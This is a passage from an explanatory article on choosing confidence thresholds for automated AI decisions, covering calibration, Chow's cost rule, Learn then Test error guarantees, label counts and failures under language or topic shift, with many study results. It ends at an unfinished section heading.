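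Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, applied a threshold of 0.90 to several models on two tasks. The first task was 172 multiple-choice questions from Spain's examination for specialist medical training, and the table gives the results for the Spanish version. The second was a set of case descriptions with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each, and the table includes the 52 cases in which the correct diagnosis was on the list.

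| Model | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Accepted at 0.90 | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Examination | 97.7% | 0.93 | 135 of 172 | 1 |
| Jev | Examination | 93.0% | 0.92 | 130 of 172 | 2 |
| Clef | Examination | 91.9% | 0.90 | 129 of 172 | 3 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Examination | 87.8% | 0.95 | 150 of 172 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Case descriptions | 63.5% | 0.70 | 22 of 52 | 1 |
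| Jev | Case descriptions | 50.0% | 0.66 | 13 of 52 | 2 |
| Clef | Case descriptions | 59.6% | 0.62 | 5 of 52 | 0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Case descriptions | 40.4% | 0.73 | 15 of 52 | 4 |

On the examination, GPT-6 Luna was underconfident. The threshold escalated 37 of its Spanish answers, of which 34 were correct, and 45 of its English answers, of which 41 were correct. Accepting all 172 Spanish answers would have let through four errors, or 2.3%, so a user who tolerates 5% errors would not have needed a threshold for them.

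Microsoft-Decision-1 was overconfident, and the same threshold accepted 13 of its 21 errors on the Spanish examination. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because at least ten of those errors had a confidence of 0.967 or more, and the highest reached 0.999. Microsoft also updates this model continually under the same name, so even a threshold fitted to it can go out of date.

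On the case descriptions, GPT-6 Luna became overconfident, so a user who had lowered its threshold after seeing the examination results would have moved it in the wrong direction. Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 had almost the same AUROC (0.80 and 0.81), but Clef's five accepted answers were all correct, while four of Microsoft-Decision-1's 15 were wrong. The error rates are very uncertain because so few answers were accepted, but the results support Madrid-García and colleagues' advice to choose and validate a threshold for each model and each task.

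Thresholds can fail more badly when moved between tasks. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested rules that reject a text when Jev's probability for "none of these options" exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.06, fitted on encyclopedia entries, rejected 69% of the texts in an emotion-labeling task even though the correct label was among the options. A threshold fitted on the emotion task was 1.00, which no probability can exceed, so it never rejected anything. In a third task, sorting news articles, a new threshold fitted on 80 pairs of labelled examples from that task rejected 82.5% of the texts without a correct option and only 3.3% of the texts with one.

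The same model can also need different thresholds in different languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three decision models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. When a user asked for the time, GPT-6 Luna chose the right label in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Across all requests, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 59% of its answers in English and 27% in Javanese. In a smaller test, the threshold needed to keep errors at or below 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

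In that study, a shared threshold mainly caused unnecessary review, but it can also let through more errors. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted thresholds on English data to allow a 5% error rate. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the error rates in German and French were 7.8% to 12.4%. When the task was to label requests to a voice assistant, the error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but coverage fell. Jev's threshold accepted 47% of the English requests and 11% of the Swahili ones.

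### Narrow scores or overlapping scores?

As noted earlier, a gap of 0.04 can mean good separation or almost none, depending on the spread of the scores. The example below shows what this means for a threshold. Both models are right 90% of the time:

| | Narrow scale | Overlapping scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on correct answers | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.89 | 0.56 |
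| Standard deviation in each group | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Standardized gap | 4 | 0.25 |
| Threshold | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers accepted | 98% | 50% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0.3% | 8.2% |

A threshold of 0.91 removes nearly all the errors on the narrow scale. With the overlapping scores, the company escalates half of the correct answers and lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8.2%.

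The standardized gap is better known as Cohen's d. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video and sound, uses it to measure how well correct and wrong answers separate. The study also uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is in the same units as the scores. In this example it equals the gap, which is 0.04 for both models, so it would not distinguish them.

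Rescaling can fix a narrow scale if it happens before rounding. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most of the token probabilities were above 0.99, while the available thresholds were about 0.005 apart. For GPT-4o-mini, none of these thresholds could accept more than 5% of the answers while keeping the error rate at 5% or less. Temperature scaling spread the scores out and raised this coverage to between 63% and 75%. With only two options, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores, so it would not have raised coverage if the threshold could be set to any value.

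Overlap between the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers is harder to fix than a difference in scale. Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, which removes differences in scale, but coverage in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages. The models were less accurate in most of those languages, and their confidence may also have separated correct answers from wrong ones less well.

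Reducing overlap requires new information about which answers are correct. *Grounded or Guessing?* trains a scorer on the internal states of models that answer questions about images. During training, the scorer also receives the state produced when a black image replaces the real one, and it is penalized unless its confidence in a correct answer is clearly higher with the real image. This discourages high confidence in answers the model could have guessed from the question alone. Without the penalty, the average AUROC across five models fell from 0.786 to 0.753. Rescaling could not have produced this improvement, but the improvement is modest. Even with the penalty, a wrong answer outranked a correct one in about one pair in five.

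## What does accepting a wrong answer cost?

When the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap, a company has to weigh the wrong answers it accepts against the reviews it pays for. Let Ce be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and Cr the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If an answer is correct with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × Ce on average, and escalating it costs Cr. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × Ce is less than Cr, which means

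p > 1 − Cr / Ce

For a calibrated score, this gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The threshold is 0.9 if an error costs as much as ten reviews, and 0.99 if it costs as much as 100. If an error costs no more than one review, the company should accept every answer.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow, who described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

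Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore counts the errors that remain after review as part of the cost of escalating. If reviewers miss a share m of the wrong answers they see, the threshold becomes

1 − Cr / [(1 − m) × Ce]

If an error costs as much as ten reviews and reviewers miss 20% of mistakes, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review falls from 0.9 to 0.875, because each review catches fewer mistakes on average. To use this adjusted threshold, a company would have to measure how often its reviewers approve a wrong answer.

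### When the scores are too high

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability that the answer is correct. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, and an error costs as much as ten reviews. Accepting one of these answers then costs as much as three reviews on average, while escalating it costs one review.

Calibration matters most near the threshold, so the score does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If errors are very expensive, the threshold is close to 0.99, and a company needs thousands of labelled answers in that range to reliably tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

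In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how badly the rule can fail when models are overconfident. They gave ten models very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of ten points, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

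The models rarely abstained, even at penalties of 10 to 100 points. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence for them, every model's average score (scaled by the penalty) rose. Gemini 3 Flash's, for example, rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten scores were still below zero, so the models would have done better by never answering. With calibrated confidence, this could not happen on average, because the threshold accepts an answer only if its expected score is positive. Gemini 3 Flash was poorly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 0.89 and an expected calibration error of 0.50.

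Telling a model the penalty for an error is not a reliable substitute for an external threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models and found that they responded to the prompt's wording but hardly at all to the stated threshold. With a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

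Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored worse than a model that always abstains.

### What Systems A and B cost

At a threshold of 0.9, System A escalates 190 of its 1,000 answers and accepts no errors, while System B escalates 90 and accepts ten errors. In units of one review, the costs are:

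| Cost of an error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 190 | 90 + 50 = 140 |
| 10 reviews | 190 | 90 + 100 = 190 |
| 20 reviews | 190 | 90 + 200 = 290 |

System A is cheaper only when an error costs more than ten reviews. AUROC and the confidence gap don't depend on what an error costs, so they can't inform this choice.

A company that applies Chow's rule to uncalibrated scores can get a poor threshold, as both systems show. Suppose an error costs as much as 100 reviews, so the rule sets the threshold at 0.99. System B then accepts only its ten answers at 0.99, all of them wrong. The total cost equals that of 1,990 reviews (990 for the answers it doesn't accept and 1,000 for the ten errors), while reviewing everything would have cost 1,000. System A accepts nothing and costs 1,000, although a threshold of 0.9 would have cost 190.

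Recalibration solves this. System A's top group gets a confidence of 1, so the rule accepts it and the cost is 190. System B's top two groups, merged at 0.989, fall just below the threshold, so the rule sends everything to review. That is the lowest-cost option for System B, since accepting the merged group would cost 1,090.

### The same ROC curve with a less accurate model

A less accurate model can have the same ROC curve as before and still cost much more to use. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, whether the model is right 95% or 70% of the time. With 100,000 answers and an error cost of ten reviews:

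| | 95% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 76,000 of 95,000 | 56,000 of 70,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1,000 of 5,000 | 6,000 of 30,000 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Answers reviewed | 23,000 | 38,000 |
| Total cost, in reviews | 33,000 | 98,000 |

Reviewing all the answers would cost 100,000, so at 70% accuracy this threshold saves almost nothing.

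A drop in accuracy also makes the confidence scores miscalibrated. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and a calibrated confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is correct. At 70% accuracy, there are only 2.3 correct answers for every wrong one, which lowers the odds at the same score to 1.1 to 1, or a 52.5% chance of being correct. To accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct, the company would have to raise its threshold to about 0.987 on the original confidence scale.

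A company could run into this by using a model that did well on routine messages for more difficult ones.

### What a strict threshold throws away

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the model had an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting its errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

The 5% here is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the model gives about 36 correct answers and five wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Using the score distributions that Yona and colleagues give, I calculate that lowering that share to 5% would require the model to discard roughly 97% of its correct answers.

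Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% discards fewer valid answers when the ranking is better: about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and they consider 0.95 far from achievable for questions that depend on knowledge. That may be too pessimistic, since Meyer and colleagues measured 0.956 on trivia questions, although with only nine errors.

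Whether the loss is worth it again depends on how much worse an error is than an unanswered question. In the simulation, the cut to 5% corresponds to a calibrated confidence of about 0.82. By Chow's rule, this is the right threshold if an error is five or six times as bad as leaving a question unanswered.

Human review costs far more than running the model. Ibrahim and Zaki priced a system in which Jev labels text and people label the items where its confidence is below 0.9. For the median task, 1,000 items cost $31 if each human label costs $0.05, and $625 if each costs $1. Full automation costs $0.027, less than a thousandth of the lower figure. With human review, the median accuracy is 94.4%, assuming the human labels are perfect.

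*Pinocchio* (2026) models a tool that answers investment analysts' questions. Sending only the less reliable answers to people lowers the cost of 1,930 queries from $96,500 to $60,244, but 27 of the 571 answers that the tool marks as reliable are wrong. The study assumed these costs rather than measuring them. If the costs cover only checking, the saving is about $1,340 for each of the 27 errors. The scheme loses money if the average error does more damage than that, and one bad number in investment analysis could easily do so.

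### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues argue that a model can answer and say that it is unsure, instead of either answering plainly or abstaining. Suppose each answer in a group is 60% likely to be correct. Abstaining on all of them avoids the 40% that are wrong but loses the 60% that are right. If the model gives the answers and says that it is unsure, the reader gets all the correct ones, and the wrong ones do less harm because the reader knows to check them. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

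One proposal is to make the confidence in a model's wording match how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. This is easier than knowing which answers are true, since it depends only on the model. But an error that the model repeats every time would still be worded confidently. Current models also do this poorly, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency and 1 is a perfect match.

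I find the argument convincing for a person reading an answer, but much less so for software that acts on one. At 60% confidence, the software still has to either issue a refund or withhold it. Even with a human reader, hedging shifts the work of checking from the company to the reader, who may not have the time or knowledge to do it.

### What happens after a false acceptance

How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone has a chance to notice it. In a model cascade, a small model answers first and passes a question to a larger one only if its confidence is below a threshold. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the small model needs 20% of the larger one's compute. If the larger model uses one unit per question, the cascade uses 0.2 units per question when it passes nothing on and 1.2 when it passes everything on. The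 cascade saves compute on the questions it doesn't pass on, which include every high-confidence error by the small model. The larger model might have answered some of those questions correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues try to prevent such errors by training the small model further. The training raises the probability of the correct answer on examples the model gets right, and lowers the model's confidence on examples it gets wrong by pushing the probabilities of all the options towards being equal. This is meant to widen the confidence gap between correct and wrong answers, and it improved the decisions about which questions to pass on. However, the model can become less accurate if the training puts too much weight on the examples it gets wrong.

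Another remedy is to look at new evidence before accepting an answer. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) applies this to questions about small details in images. On these questions, an earlier cascade relied on the small model's confidence from a single view and let confident errors through. In *SpecLook*, the small model picks a region of the image, zooms in and answers again. The system accepts the answer if it has not changed and both confidences are at least 0.98. In the paper's tests, every wrong first answer with a confidence of at least 0.98 either changed or lost its high confidence after zooming. The second look can remove accepted errors but cannot add any, because an answer that passes both tests would also have passed the first one alone. But when the model picks no region to zoom into, the system still relies on a single look.

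*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that is cheap to run handles every case, a language model rescores the uncertain ones, and people see only those that remain uncertain. If the classifier is confident but wrong, neither the language model nor a person checks its answer.

In medicine, accepting a wrong "healthy" prediction can end the investigation, while a false alarm usually leads to another test that can correct it. Language models seem prone to the more dangerous mistake of missing a disease. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on whether intensive-care patients had a particular disease. Llama 3.3 70B recognized the disease in 36% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those who didn't. The study scored yes-or-no answers without using confidence, so we can't tell how many of the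 missed diagnoses a confidence threshold would have sent to a doctor.

British hospitals use DERM, an AI system, to assess images of suspicious skin lesions. It can discharge a patient from the urgent cancer pathway if it judges the lesion to be benign, which is the same kind of decision, although DERM is not a language model. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, reviewed the company's data on 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023. DERM missed about 3% of cancers and 5% of melanomas. Only 27,747 of the lesions had a final outcome and were assessed with a recent version of DERM.

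In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues also report that 99.5% of the lesions DERM called benign were not skin cancer, and 99.9% were not melanoma. DERM has roughly a 3% chance of missing cancer in a patient who has it, while a patient it clears has a 0.5% chance of having cancer.

With five cancers per 1,000 cleared lesions, skipping the dermatologist's review is worthwhile on average only if missing a cancer is less than 200 times as bad as doing a review, assuming the dermatologist would have found the cancer. For melanoma alone, at one per 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times. Some cleared lesions are riskier than average, and for those the limit is lower.

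An agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can base later steps on an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent reads the message about the double charge and labels it "order tracking" with high confidence. It looks up the parcel, finds that it arrived last week, writes a reply saying so and closes the ticket. The later steps are all correct given the label, so high confidence in them doesn't help detect the first error.

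Even low error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and 1.3% of accepted steps are wrong (the table's figure for 95% accuracy), 23% of its tasks contain at least one wrong step. If 9.7% of accepted steps are wrong, 87% of its tasks do. This assumes errors are independent, and some agents notice and correct their mistakes, so the share of failed tasks could be lower.

Yona and colleagues argue that access to search tools makes a model's awareness of its own uncertainty more important. An agent that is wrongly confident doesn't search when it should and can't judge well whether to believe a result that contradicts its answer. Tests that score only the final answer can miss this weakness when the search tool works.

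Alves and Vermeersch recommend a higher accuracy target where errors are hard to reverse, such as a wrong entry in a patient record. By the same reasoning, an agent could look up a parcel at moderate confidence but need much higher confidence to pay out money, which is harder to undo.

### Errors with different costs

Chow's rule as stated above uses a single cost for all errors, but *UtilityBench* gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost. Several language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model converted these choices into a cost L for each question. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1 and a median set to 2 by design.

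Half of the questions have an answer and half call for a refusal, for instance because they lack necessary information. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a needless refusal loses two. For a question that has an answer, the model should give one if its chance of being correct is at least

(L − 2) / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule again. An error scores 1 + L points less than a correct answer, and a needless refusal scores three points less. For a question with the median L, the threshold is 0, so the model should always answer. For the question with the highest L, the threshold is 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 is right only for questions where L is 29.

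The results for 20 models show how much a count of errors can miss. *UtilityBench* ranks models by UtilityAUC, which averages the points earned as the system accepts more and more responses, starting with the highest-scored. It runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. From the published rates, we can work out how many answers of each kind a model gave:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
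|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,949 | 5,070 |
| Wrong answers | about 4,060 | about 4,040 |
| Needless refusals | about 260 | about 330 |
| UtilityAUC | 0.668 | 0.717 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made almost the same number of errors, and GPT-5.1 answered slightly more of the questions it should have refused. If all errors had counted equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have scored slightly higher. GPT-5.1 scored higher because its errors were on less harmful questions. Accuracy, AUROC and the confidence gap don't capture this difference because they weight all errors equally.

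The costs are rough. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The penalty for a needless refusal is also a choice. The order of the models hardly changes for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changes substantially for penalties of 16 or more.

A business's estimates of its own costs are usually more accurate than a benchmark's. For the message sorter, suppose a review costs $2, a useless tracking link costs $5 in follow-up work and a mistaken refund costs $100. Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.6 for "order tracking" and 0.98 for "refund". Errors in the probabilities are a second reason to set thresholds by label. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate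 threshold for each class.

The company should set these costs itself rather than leave them to the model. When *UtilityBench* prompted four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, UtilityAUC rose by 0.10 or more for two models but by about 0.01 or less for the other two.

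## How can a threshold keep a promised error rate?

A company that cannot put a price on every error can promise an error rate instead, for example that at most 5% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. The threshold then has to keep this promise on messages that nobody has labelled yet. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the target, including which error rate it limits.
2. Label a random sample of answers to the kind of questions the system will receive.
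3. Choose a threshold on this sample.
4. Check the threshold on fresh answers that played no part in choosing it.
5. Start again from step 2 when the questions or the model change.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) advises users who care about both accuracy and coverage to pick the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting their target accuracy. For a 95% target, this means lowering the threshold on a labelled sample as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of the accepted answers correct. But a threshold chosen this way misses the target on new data about half the time.

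### Why meeting the target on a sample is not enough

The accuracy measured on a sample differs by chance from the true accuracy. If a threshold's true accuracy is 99% and the sample contains 500 accepted answers, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 500), or 0.44 percentage points. A threshold with a true accuracy of 98.5% would have a measured accuracy of at least 99% in about one in four samples of that size.

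Accuracy usually falls as the threshold falls, so the simple rule stops where the sample accuracy barely meets the target. Brom and Weigang (2026) argue in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the true accuracy at that point is about as likely to be below the target as above it. More labels bring the true accuracy closer to the target, but it still falls short about half the time.

The thresholds that Yao and colleagues fitted separately for each language had the same problem. They exceeded the permitted 5% error rate in 47% of 200 random splits of the voice-assistant requests.

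### A lower bound, tested from the strictest threshold down

The remedy is to leave a margin for bad luck, which can be set with the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. For c correct answers out of n accepted, the bound is the true accuracy at which a sample of n would contain c or more correct answers only 5% of the time. With 495 correct answers out of 500, the sample accuracy is 99% but the lower bound is 97.9%. For the bound to reach 99%, a sample of 500 can contain at most one wrong answer, while the simple rule allows five.

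A company that tests many thresholds also gets many chances to be lucky. Learn then Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, deals with this by fixing the order of the tests. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves down, stops at the first one whose lower bound misses the target, and uses the last one that passed. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 labelled messages with a target of 95%:

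| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Sample accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| 0.70 | 750 | 36 | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.60 | 850 | 51 | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The simple rule gives a threshold of 0.70. Learn then Test skips 0.98 because 50 answers are too few to pass even without an error. The thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 then pass, but 0.80 fails, so the method stops there and uses 0.90. The company accepts 400 messages instead of 750.

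The fixed order keeps the total risk at 5%, however many thresholds the company tests. The procedure can only end at a threshold whose true accuracy is below 95% if the first such threshold on the way down passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk equally among all the thresholds, so it needs more labels. Yao and colleagues tested 50 thresholds at 90% confidence, again allowing 5% errors. With this correction, even a threshold with no errors had to accept at least 122 labelled answers to pass. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order lowers that minimum to 45. With only about a hundred labels per language, neither method could approve a threshold on their exploratory data.

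### How many labels does this take?

Learn then Test needs at least 59 accepted answers for a 95% accuracy target, even if none of them is wrong, because 0.95⁵⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is just below it. The closely related Beta rule needs 58. It starts with equal weight on every possible accuracy, updates on the labels, and requires a 95% probability that the true accuracy meets the target. This is the same as adding one correct answer to the sample before calculating the Clopper–Pearson bound.

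| Target accuracy | Beta rule, no wrong answers | Learn then Test, no wrong answers | Learn then Test, one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 298 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.5% | 597 | 598 | 947 |

These are numbers of accepted answers. If the threshold accepts half of all answers, the company has to label twice as many.

With too few labels, a rule based on a lower bound accepts nothing. When Brom and Weigang used 250 labels and a target of 99%, no such rule found a threshold for any model. The simple rule still chose thresholds, but they missed the target in 50% to 65% of random splits.

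Setting a separate threshold for each label, such as "refund" or "order tracking", multiplies the number of labelled answers needed, because each threshold needs its own sample. In Brom and Weigang's data, the models used 59 labels, with about 17 labelled answers for each. When Brom and Weigang applied the Beta rule label by label at a target of 99%, it accepted nothing.

### Testing the rules

Brom and Weigang compared the rules on Jev and on five versions of Laya, a decision model with openly available weights. The main data were 2,000 voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and the same 2,000 in English. For each request, the model chose among five labels, one of which was correct. Two of the Laya versions had extra training on 11,274 other Portuguese requests.

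Since nobody can measure accuracy on all future requests, the 2,000 requests stood in for them. Brom and Weigang drew 1,000 labelled requests at random with replacement, chose a threshold with each rule, and checked whether its accuracy on all 2,000 met the target. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of model, language and target. Some of the results were:

| Model, language and target | Broken promises, simple rule | Broken promises, Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, simple rule | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
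|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, English, 99% | 49% | 2% | 880 | 447 |
| Jev, Portuguese, 99% | 39% | 1% | 848 | 338 |
| Laya with extra training (multilingual), Portuguese, 99% | 41% | 2% | 953 | 851 |
| Laya (typed-decisions version), English, 95% | 49% | 3% | 868 | 811 |
| Jev, English, 95% | 0% | 0% | 999 | 994 |

In the last row, both rules keep the promise easily because Jev gets about 96% of the English requests right even without a threshold.

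Adding further languages and four other kinds of text, including news headlines and financial tweets, brought the total to 190 evaluations. Brom and Weigang counted a rule as failing if it clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the draws. The simple rule failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none.

The Beta rule exceeded its promised limit in one evaluation, with a rate of 5.5%, and six others were inconclusive. It accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and never accepted fewer on average. This is mainly because Brom and Weigang's version of the rule does not stop at the first threshold that fails. It uses a lower threshold if one passes, which is also why it has no guarantee.

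Jev's coverage falls so sharply at 99% partly because its probabilities are rounded to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers have a confidence of exactly 1.00, so even the strictest possible threshold accepts most answers. In one half of the English data, 780 of 1,000 answers had this confidence and four of them were wrong, one more than Learn then Test allows for 780 accepted answers at a 99% target. A single extra error in the sample can therefore reduce the number of answers the company accepts from more than 700 per 1,000 to none. The average of 447 includes both kinds of sample, and the promise counts as kept when the rule accepts nothing.

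In Portuguese, four of the 728 answers at 1.00 were wrong. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. The four errors contradict this only if 1.00 is taken literally. Because of rounding, 1.00 means any probability of at least 0.995, which is compatible with the measured accuracy of 99.45% (95% confidence interval 98.6% to 99.85%). A company using Jev cannot remove these errors by raising the threshold, since Jev has no confidence value above 1.00.

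Some targets can't be met no matter how many labels a company collects. In one of the other tests, the models rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, given only the claim. Just 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were correct, and no rule could set a threshold that met a 90% target. When Brom and Weigang made the question easier by reducing the scale to two levels, true or false, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were correct.

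### What keeping the promise costs

A threshold that keeps a promised error rate is not necessarily the cheapest one. Brom and Weigang also applied the cost-minimising threshold from Chow's rule to the Portuguese requests. The costs below are per answer, with one review as the unit:

| Model | Error costs 10 reviews | Error costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual Laya, original scores | 0.99 | 3.04 |
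| Multilingual Laya, after temperature scaling | 0.79 | 1.28 |

Reviewing every answer would cost 1, so at 100 to 1 using Laya cost more than reviewing everything, even after recalibration. At 10 to 1, Jev cost 0.248 without fitting, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to labelled answers.

Fitting the threshold to minimise cost can also go wrong when errors have a very high cost, because the result depends on a handful of wrong answers. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the multilingual Laya with extra training had a cost of 0.90 with a fitted threshold and 0.59 with the threshold from Chow's rule.

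At a target of 99%, switching from the simple rule to the Beta rule required about 14 extra reviews per error prevented with this version of Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the stricter rule would cost a company more than it saves with either model. Keeping the promised error rate may still be worth the money, for instance if a contract requires it.

### When new data differ from the sample

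Learn then Test guarantees its result only if future answers come from the same source as the labelled sample. Brom and Weigang checked six cases on about 3,000 new requests per language from the same public collection. The rules with a lower bound, including Learn then Test, met the promised error rate in four cases and failed in the other two.

One failure occurred with the multilingual Laya that had extra training, where Learn then Test broke a 99% promise in 30% of the draws. The model's overall accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original requests to 96.5% on the new ones. The original requests may have been too easy for it, since some could have been near copies of its training data. The other failure occurred with the English version of Laya, where the threshold broke a 95% promise in 6.1% of the draws. That model's accuracy was about the same on the new requests, but its confidence ranked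 them differently. A company would notice the larger failure by checking the threshold on fresh labelled answers, but it would need a lot of them to notice the smaller one.

Changing the language caused bigger failures. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds for Jev on English requests and applied them to the same requests in 51 other locales (languages as used in particular countries). A 95% promise held in eight locales. In the other 43, it failed in 31% to 100% of the draws, and Learn then Test did no better than the simple rule.

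This happened because accuracy had little room to drop. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were correct, 1.2 percentage points above the target. The promise held in every locale where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and failed wherever it was at least 1.2 points lower. Jev's expected calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all the locales, so checking calibration would have given no warning. A company that expects accuracy to drop can set its threshold for a stricter target than the one it promises.

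Labelling a sample in each language helps, but the company may then accept very few answers. Brom and Weigang did this for the multilingual Laya without extra training. A 95% promise held in 35 of the 51 locales with Learn then Test, compared with three with the simple rule. But in the median locale, Learn then Test accepted 45 answers per 1,000, while the simple rule accepted 257.

Ordinary typing errors can also break a promise. Brom and Weigang added typos to 10% of the words in the English requests, swapped some neighbouring words and removed punctuation. Jev's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.8%, and a 95% promise based on clean text broke in 75% of the draws. The promise broke in nine of the 12 conditions with typos for Jev, and in 11 for the multilingual Laya with extra training. The labelled sample should therefore contain messages as customers type them.

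A change of subject has a similar effect. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports one decision model's error rates on answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. The rates were 3.9% on a biology test, 7.5% on a cybersecurity test, and 38% on questions about scientific papers, although only 21 answers in that last group were that confident.

### Choosing the threshold again

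The questions can change over time even if the company serves the same customers. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests. Partway through, some streams began to include requests on five new topics, while in others two pairs of labels swapped meanings. They checked whether at least 95% of the accepted answers were correct in each batch of 500 requests after the change.

| Response to the change | Batches below 95%, new topics | Batches below 95%, swapped labels |
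|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and threshold | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Choose a new threshold for every batch with Learn then Test | 37% | 21% |

Choosing a new threshold worked best but required 302 labels per 1,000 requests in the streams with new topics and 572 in those with swapped labels. Even then, the error rate exceeded the promised rate in more than a fifth of the batches. After such a large change, someone should decide whether the model is still suitable.

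The company also has to check a random sample of the answers it accepts. Employees already label the escalated answers, but those have low confidence, so they can't show how many errors get past the threshold. Brom and Weigang's simulation labelled 5% of the accepted answers at random. At that rate, a company that accepts 1,000 answers a day would get 50 labels a day and need at least six days to collect the 299 required for a 99% promise.

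### Other bounds for language models

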